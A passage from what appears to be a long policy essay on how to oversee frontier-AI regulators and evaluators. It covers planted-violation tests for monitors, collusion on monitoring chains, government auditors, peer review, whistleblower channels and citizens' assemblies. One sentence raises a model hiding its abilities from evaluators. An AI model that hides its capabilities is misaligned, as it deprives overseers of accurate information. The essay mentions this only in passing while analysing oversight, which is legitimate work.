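If a real second rater matched 70 percent of the ratings, the agreement would therefore be weaker than that figure suggests. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure that is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, would be (0.70 − 0.313) / (1 − 0.313), or about 0.56. The weighted version that Prabhakar and colleagues recommend also treats a disagreement between "strong" and "failing" as worse than one between neighbouring ratings.

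High agreement between raters would show that different people can use the test consistently, but not that it contains the right questions. Two raters who both work in AI safety might agree on every rating and both overlook something that matters more to a nurse or a small software company. Letting people outside the field choose some of the questions would help. Developers should also be able to comment on the results. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a judging body that would give the organisations under review no seat but would publish their replies unchanged beside its judgements.

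## Whether the chain of overseers can end

Whoever applies such tests to a regulator is also an overseer, and may be careless or biased. Anyone who checked the testers would need to be checked too. People still quote the Roman poet Juvenal's question, "Who will guard the guards?", to suggest that oversight can never be secure.

### The argument premise by premise

The worry depends on four premises, and each of the usual answers rejects one of them:

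| Premise | Answer that rejects it |
|---|---|
| Every overseer needs someone to check it | Some people are trustworthy, and voters have reasons of their own to act |
| Only another overseer can do the checking | A test with a known answer can do it instead |
| Overseers cannot check one another in a circle | They can, if each has something to lose |
| The number of overseers is finite | Nobody rejects this |

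If all four premises hold, the chain of checkers cannot go on forever or loop back on itself. It must end with a checker whom nobody checks, so no arrangement is ever fully secure.

One can also accept this conclusion without giving up on oversight, because the argument proves that some risk always remains but not that the risk is large. An auditor who catches half of a regulator's failures is useful even if nobody audits the auditor.

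### Trustworthy guardians and self-interested voters

Juvenal joked that husbands who hired guards to keep their wives faithful couldn't trust the guards. Plato had been more hopeful, and one character in the *Republic* thinks it absurd that a guardian should need a guard. Hurwicz (2007) took a position between the two in his Nobel lecture in economics, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?*

Some people have both ethical standards that rule out corruption and enough power or prestige to restrain others. Hurwicz called them "intervenors" and thought they existed but were rare. A chain of overseers can end with such a person, but outsiders need a way to recognise one, because every candidate will claim to qualify.

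Voters can end the chain without being unusually virtuous. If elected supervisors tolerate corrupt inspectors, voters can remove the supervisors and have reason to, because they suffer from the corruption. Unelected officials can have selfish reasons to be honest too. Hurwicz described an agency whose members took bribes and passed a share to their supervisors, who passed a share to their own. Senior judicial officials then set up a sting that led to arrests. The sting advanced the officials' careers and protected them from blame.

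Hurwicz did not think self-interest always produces honest enforcement, and he gave Prohibition, the American ban on alcohol, as a likely counterexample. Voters also can't punish failures they never hear about, which is a problem while CAISSI publishes none of its research.

### Testing the monitor with planted violations

Suppose Ann owns a restaurant and pays Bob to compare the till with the bills every night. Only Bob knows whether he did it. If Ann pays him a bonus for each mismatch he reports, he can invent mismatches, but if she pays him the same whatever he reports, he can skip the work.

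*But Who Will Monitor the Monitor?* (Rahman, 2012) proposed a contract to solve this problem. In Rahman's 2010 working paper of the same title, Ann sometimes secretly takes money from the till. On those nights she pays Bob only if he reports a mismatch, and on other nights she pays him only if he reports none. Bob has to count the money to know which report will earn his wage.

A simple example shows how much the monitor must stand to lose. Suppose that checking a case costs the monitor 1, and that 5 percent of cases are planted violations. A monitor who reports "nothing found" without looking saves 1 per case but misses every planted violation. If the penalty for missing one is *F*, this laziness costs 0.05 × *F* per case on average. The monitor has a reason to check only if

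0.05 × *F* ≥ 1,

so *F* must be at least 20. If only 1 percent of cases were planted, *F* would have to be at least 100.

False alarms need a penalty as well, or the monitor could report a violation every time. But under Ann's contract, Bob would unfairly lose his wage if he truthfully reported a waiter's theft on a night when Ann had taken nothing. Rahman's model avoids this by giving the workers no reason to misbehave unless the owner asks them to. A real regulator could avoid it by planting some cases it knew to be clean and penalizing the monitor only on cases whose answer it knew.

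Rahman also explains why nobody has to watch the monitor for every possible shortcut. A suitable test can expose any shortcut that sometimes changes what the monitor reports. A shortcut that never changes the reports, whatever the workers do, need not be prevented, because a monitor who takes it detects violations just as well as one who does the job properly.

American authorities already use such tests. They superimpose images of bombs on airport inspectors' screens, and government investigators have smuggled nuclear materials across the border to see whether patrols would notice. Police departments have dropped wallets containing marked money near their own officers.

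The method works only if the monitor can't tell a planted case from a real one. Rahman acknowledges that it fails if the worker tells the monitor which cases are planted. The owner must also pay as promised, and the monitor must be able to afford the penalty.

These conditions are easiest to meet when an evaluator of frontier AI does small, repeated tasks. A regulator could hide invented records of a break-in among the transcripts that the evaluator reads. If each transcript takes ten minutes to check, a penalty of 20 times the cost of checking is 200 minutes' pay. METR's eleven-week assessment at Anthropic took roughly 140 person-days, so the same ratio would make the penalty 2,800 days' pay, or almost 13 years of one person's work. A small non-profit that took no fee for the assessment could hardly pay that.

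A regulator would also struggle to test an evaluator with an entirely fake assessment. It would need a realistic model with a known hidden fault, and probably the developer's help. A developer that preferred an inattentive evaluator could warn it about the test.

Even a diligent evaluator may miss the fault, because the science is immature. If careful work finds only half of the planted faults, *F* must rise to 40, and a diligent evaluator still pays an average of 0.05 × 0.5 × 40 = 1 per case in penalties. Few evaluators would accept this without a much higher fee. Planted tests therefore work well for checking whether someone is reading the logs, but they are a poor way to enforce good judgement about new dangers.

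### Overseers who watch one another

Hurwicz also described a circle of guards in which A watches a treasure, B watches A, C watches B, and A also watches C. Constitutions apply a similar idea to governments. James Madison wrote in 1788 that "ambition must be made to counteract ambition", so that each branch would have reasons to resist the others. According to Silver, the *Federalist* essays, which Madison wrote with two colleagues, show deep concern about people judging their own cause and hold that separating powers alone does not prevent it.

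*A republican dispersion of powers* (Pettit, 2020) traces the idea to republican Rome, where two consuls shared the highest executive office. Modern states also give some power to partly independent bodies such as central banks and inspectorates, and citizens can contest decisions in court, in the media or on the streets. *Guarantor institutions* argues that countries need specialised watchdogs because legislatures, executives and courts cannot credibly protect every constitutional norm, even together.

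*Guarding the guardians* (Guimaraes and Sheedy, 2017) uses self-interest to explain why powerful people would accept such limits when nobody has authority over them. When rulers share power, more people benefit from the existing rules and want to defend them, which makes the rulers' promises to obey those rules more credible.

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom found people overseeing one another with little help from the state. In some Spanish irrigation systems, farmers take turns drawing water from a canal. A farmer whose turn is ending would like to keep the gate open longer, but the next farmer is already waiting beside it and would lose water. Watching takes almost no effort. Ostrom called systems with many independent centres of decision "polycentric". As Hurwicz noted, Ostrom and two colleagues rejected Thomas Hobbes's view that enforcement needs an external authority.

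Frontier AI has many overseers, but most, including CAISI, UK AISI and METR, depend on developers for access. Suppose three overseers each miss a certain kind of danger 30 percent of the time. If their mistakes are independent, all three miss it only 2.7 percent of the time. But if the developer's records hide the danger from everyone in 20 percent of cases, and the 30 percent rate applies independently in the rest, all three miss it about 22 percent of the time. Adding a fourth overseer with the same access would lower this only to about 21 percent.

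An overseer with a different source of information would help more. It could have a legal right to inspect the developer's computers, for example, or receive reports from employees and accident victims.

### When overseers collude

Members of a circle can also agree not to police one another. Strulovici (2021), in *Learning and Corruption on Monitoring Chains*, objects that Hurwicz's guards indirectly control their own guards, which makes collusion easier. The paper then shows that a straight chain is also vulnerable if monitors can take bribes from the people they catch.

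Suppose an offender faces a fine of 10. The offender would pay a monitor up to 10 to keep quiet, so the reward for reporting the offence must be at least 10. But that reward tempts the monitor to make false accusations. If the next monitor catches half of those, the fine for a false accusation must be at least 20, and the next monitor needs a reward of at least 20 to refuse a bribe. The minimum reward doubles with each monitor and exceeds 10,000 by the eleventh.

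Strulovici proves that honest monitoring requires unlimited rewards or punishments if monitors have no ethical motives, investigations sometimes fail, and neighbouring monitors can collude. Once the rewards stop growing, someone in the chain no longer has a reason to investigate honestly. The monitor just below can then lie without fear, and so can everyone further down.

Real monitors often have ethical motives, and Strulovici takes the result to show how much institutions need those motives. He gives Hurwicz's "intervenors" a larger role than Hurwicz did. In frontier AI, a bribe could be continued access or a future job, and the two sides might never have to discuss it.

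### Auditors, inspectors general and courts

In practice, governments combine several imperfect checks. In the United States, the Government Accountability Office audits federal agencies for Congress. Its October 2026 report, *Artificial Intelligence*, examined how the Defense Department oversees its own use of AI. The department had adopted a strategy in January that put speed first, and by February it had reported 378 uses of AI.

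The Pentagon office that oversees responsible use of AI had filled only three of its ten authorised posts as of February, according to Oliverio (2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*). Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) reported that the department's coordinating council did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025 and still had no charter. Officials in four parts of the department told the Government Accountability Office that, during this gap, they had run into problems that collaboration would have helped to solve.

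The department agreed to define the council's role and deal with the staffing problem, but GAO cannot force it to. GAO's earlier recommendations have had mixed results. The department set up a yearly review of its AI strategy, which GAO accepted as meeting one recommendation. GAO had also asked for a timeline for defining and identifying the department's AI workforce. The department sent a plan in August 2024, but GAO had received nothing further by September 2025. In the 2026 report, GAO suggested that Congress consider ordering the department to carry out GAO's earlier recommendations on AI.

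Another GAO audit examined the Pentagon's weapons-testing office. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office in May 2025 to cut its authorised civilian posts from 126 to 30, according to Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*. Staffing later partly recovered. Auditors can document that an overseer has been weakened, but usually only after the damage has happened.

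Inspectors general work inside a department and report to both its head and Congress. In November 2024 the DoD Office of Inspector General found that the Pentagon's AI office was late with its AI policy and with the plan for carrying out its AI strategy. The delays had left other officials unsure who was responsible for what.

About ten weeks later, President Trump dismissed the department's inspector general and more than a dozen others without giving Congress the notice the law requires. A federal judge later found the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate anyone. Nothing suggests that the AI report led to the department inspector general's dismissal. GAO is harder for a president to control because it belongs to Congress, and the ruling in *Trump v. Slaughter* does not change that.

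Courts can overturn a regulator's decision, but this can take more than a decade. The European Commission fined the chipmaker Intel €1.06 billion in 2009 for abusing its dominant position. An EU court annulled the fine in 2022, and the EU's highest court upheld that judgment in 2024. If a case about an AI model took as long, it would end years after people had stopped using the model.

Courts also protect companies better than they protect people who think a regulator did too little. In 1985 the US Supreme Court held that judges should generally presume they cannot review an agency's decision not to enforce the law.

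### Regulators who review other regulators

Foreign experts can judge a regulator's work without depending on its government. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, audits national aviation regulators. In 2015 it publicly warned of serious safety concerns about Thailand's regulator. Japan and South Korea stopped Thai airlines from adding flights. Thailand created a new regulator and recertified its airlines, and the agency lifted its warning in 2017.

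A review of Japan's nuclear regulator worked much less well. In 2007 a team organised by the IAEA judged the regulator effectively independent, although it belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power. The team suggested making this independence clearer in law. A parliamentary inquiry later blamed the 2011 Fukushima disaster on collusion between the government, regulators and the plant's operator.

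The Basel Committee sets international banking standards and compares countries' rules with them. In 2014 it gave the EU's capital rules its second-lowest grade, "materially non-compliant". The EU nevertheless kept some of the exemptions the reviewers had criticised.

Thailand had the strongest reason to respond, because other countries could turn away its planes. Reviewers who can only publish their findings have to rely on embarrassment, and they may be gentle if they expect the people they are reviewing to review them later.

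No comparable scheme exists for AI regulators. Rost reports that the United States withdrew from joint testing with other countries' AI institutes. Rost also considers the coordinating role of the institutes' network increasingly nominal. The AI Office and UK AISI could still start by exchanging a few examiners to review how each host handled its last ten serious warnings.

### Expiry dates, waiting periods and reasons for not acting

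An expiry date makes legislators decide whether an overseer should continue. After Watergate, Congress passed a law that provided for independent counsels to investigate senior officials and that needed regular renewal. Congress let the law lapse in 1992, revived it in 1994 and let it expire for good in 1999. By then, Kenneth Starr's long investigation of President Clinton had helped persuade many politicians in both parties that independent counsels had too little restraint. But legislators could also use an expiry date to get rid of a good overseer that had annoyed them.

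Waiting periods depend on someone being willing to enforce them. In 2019 the European Banking Authority allowed its executive director to leave for a financial industry lobby group. The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU bodies, concluded in 2020 that the authority should have forbidden the move. The authority accepted stricter rules, but the director had already started the new job.

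When a regulator decides not to act, outsiders often have nothing to examine. In December 2010 Britain's Financial Services Authority closed its investigation into the failure of Royal Bank of Scotland with a statement of about 300 words. A year later, after public protests, it published a 452-page report in which it admitted serious flaws in its own supervision. Regular explanations of decisions not to act would help outsiders estimate *q*, the chance that an overseer acts after noticing a problem.

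### What applies to the three government bodies

| Device | CAISSI | AI Office | UK AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| National or EU auditor | GAO | European Court of Auditors | National Audit Office |
| Inspector general or similar | The Commerce Department's inspector general | The Commission's internal auditors; the European Ombudsman | The government's internal auditors |
| Courts and appeals | Little to review, since it issues no binding orders | EU courts can annul fines and orders | Little to review, since it issues no binding orders |
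| Peer review by other regulators | Missing | Missing | Missing |
| Expiry date | Missing | Missing, though the AI Act provides for an evaluation of the office | Missing |
| Waiting period | Limits on lobbying former colleagues, but no general ban on joining a developer | The Commission can restrict conflicting jobs for two years | Civil-service rules, strictest for senior staff |
| Duty to publish reasons for not acting | Missing | Missing | Missing |

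All three bodies have an auditor, but an auditor that examines a whole government may not get to a small AI team for years. The most useful addition would probably be a duty to publish reasons for not acting. A regulator could publish a paragraph on each serious warning it decided not to pursue, and could delay publication or leave out details that would help attackers. The regulator could start doing this without a new law, and auditors and legislators would then know which decisions to examine.

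### Checks from below

Employees often notice a problem long before an auditor does. ABC News reported, for instance, that former officials had revealed CAISSI's informal reporting line to the White House. The AI Office has a confidential channel for employees of AI companies and, according to McNeil, another for users who want to report illegal conduct. California's SB 53 protects certain employees who report catastrophic risks. These measures help people report developers, but a tester inside a regulator also needs someone other than the director to report to. CAISSI's staff can go to the inspector general.

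A confidential channel may still expose the person who uses it. *Corruption, Intimidation, and Whistle-blowing* (Chassang and Padró i Miquel, 2014) models a principal who relies on a monitor's reports about an agent. If the principal intervenes only after a report, the agent can infer from any intervention that the monitor has talked, and so can threaten retaliation. It is therefore safer for the principal to make some interventions that don't depend on reports.

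Suppose a regulator receives a tip about a company in 10 months out of 100 and inspects each time. If it makes no other inspections, the company can infer from any inspection that somebody reported it. If the regulator also inspects in 18 of the other 90 months, only 10 of its 28 inspections follow a tip, so an inspection implies only a 36 percent chance that somebody reported the company. The extra inspections take staff time, but they may also find problems that nobody reported.

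Citizens' assemblies give ordinary people time to study a question before they judge it. Organisers choose the members by lot, so companies can't know in advance whom to lobby. In Ireland, an assembly of 99 citizens and a judge recommended liberalising the abortion law in 2017, and about two-thirds of voters approved the change in a referendum the following year.

France's climate assembly had less influence. Its 150 members made 149 proposals, which President Macron had promised to pass on unfiltered. In 2021 the members rated how well the government had taken their proposals into account, giving it an average of 3.3 out of 10.

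An assembly on AI could say how much risk people would accept for faster medical progress, and whether a regulator had answered its critics adequately. It could not determine whether a model was hiding its abilities, and whoever chose the experts who briefed it could sway its conclusions. It would be most useful as a check if it questioned the regulator's head in public every year and a parliament had to respond to its conclusions.

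### Whether more layers blur responsibility

Each extra layer of reviewers gives the others an excuse to be less careful. A company's testers may leave a doubt for the board to resolve, the board may leave it for the regulator, and after an accident each can blame the other two. Suppose one careful reviewer would find 80 percent of serious faults, while three reviewers who rely on one another would each find only 35 percent. Even if their mistakes are independent, the three together would find about 73 percent (1 − 0.65³).

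This is a strong objection to giving several people the same task, but overseers can have different tasks. Rosenbacke and colleagues mention rocket launches, in which someone asks every station whether it is ready and a single "no-go" holds the launch. Each station has its own task, so the person responsible for the engines can't blame the person who watches the weather.

One proposal for AI is to name the person responsible for each decision and record any objections. This would show who was responsible even when a committee was involved, without making one person take the blame for a whole institution's failure. Naming people is useful only if the record can lead to consequences.

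The same division of labour can keep the chain of overseers short. A national auditor can check whether the regulator read the evidence, followed up the warnings and recorded its reasons, without deciding again whether a model is safe. This takes far fewer AI specialists than testing the model did. A parliamentary committee can then ask what the regulator changed after the audit, and it needs no AI specialists to understand the answer.
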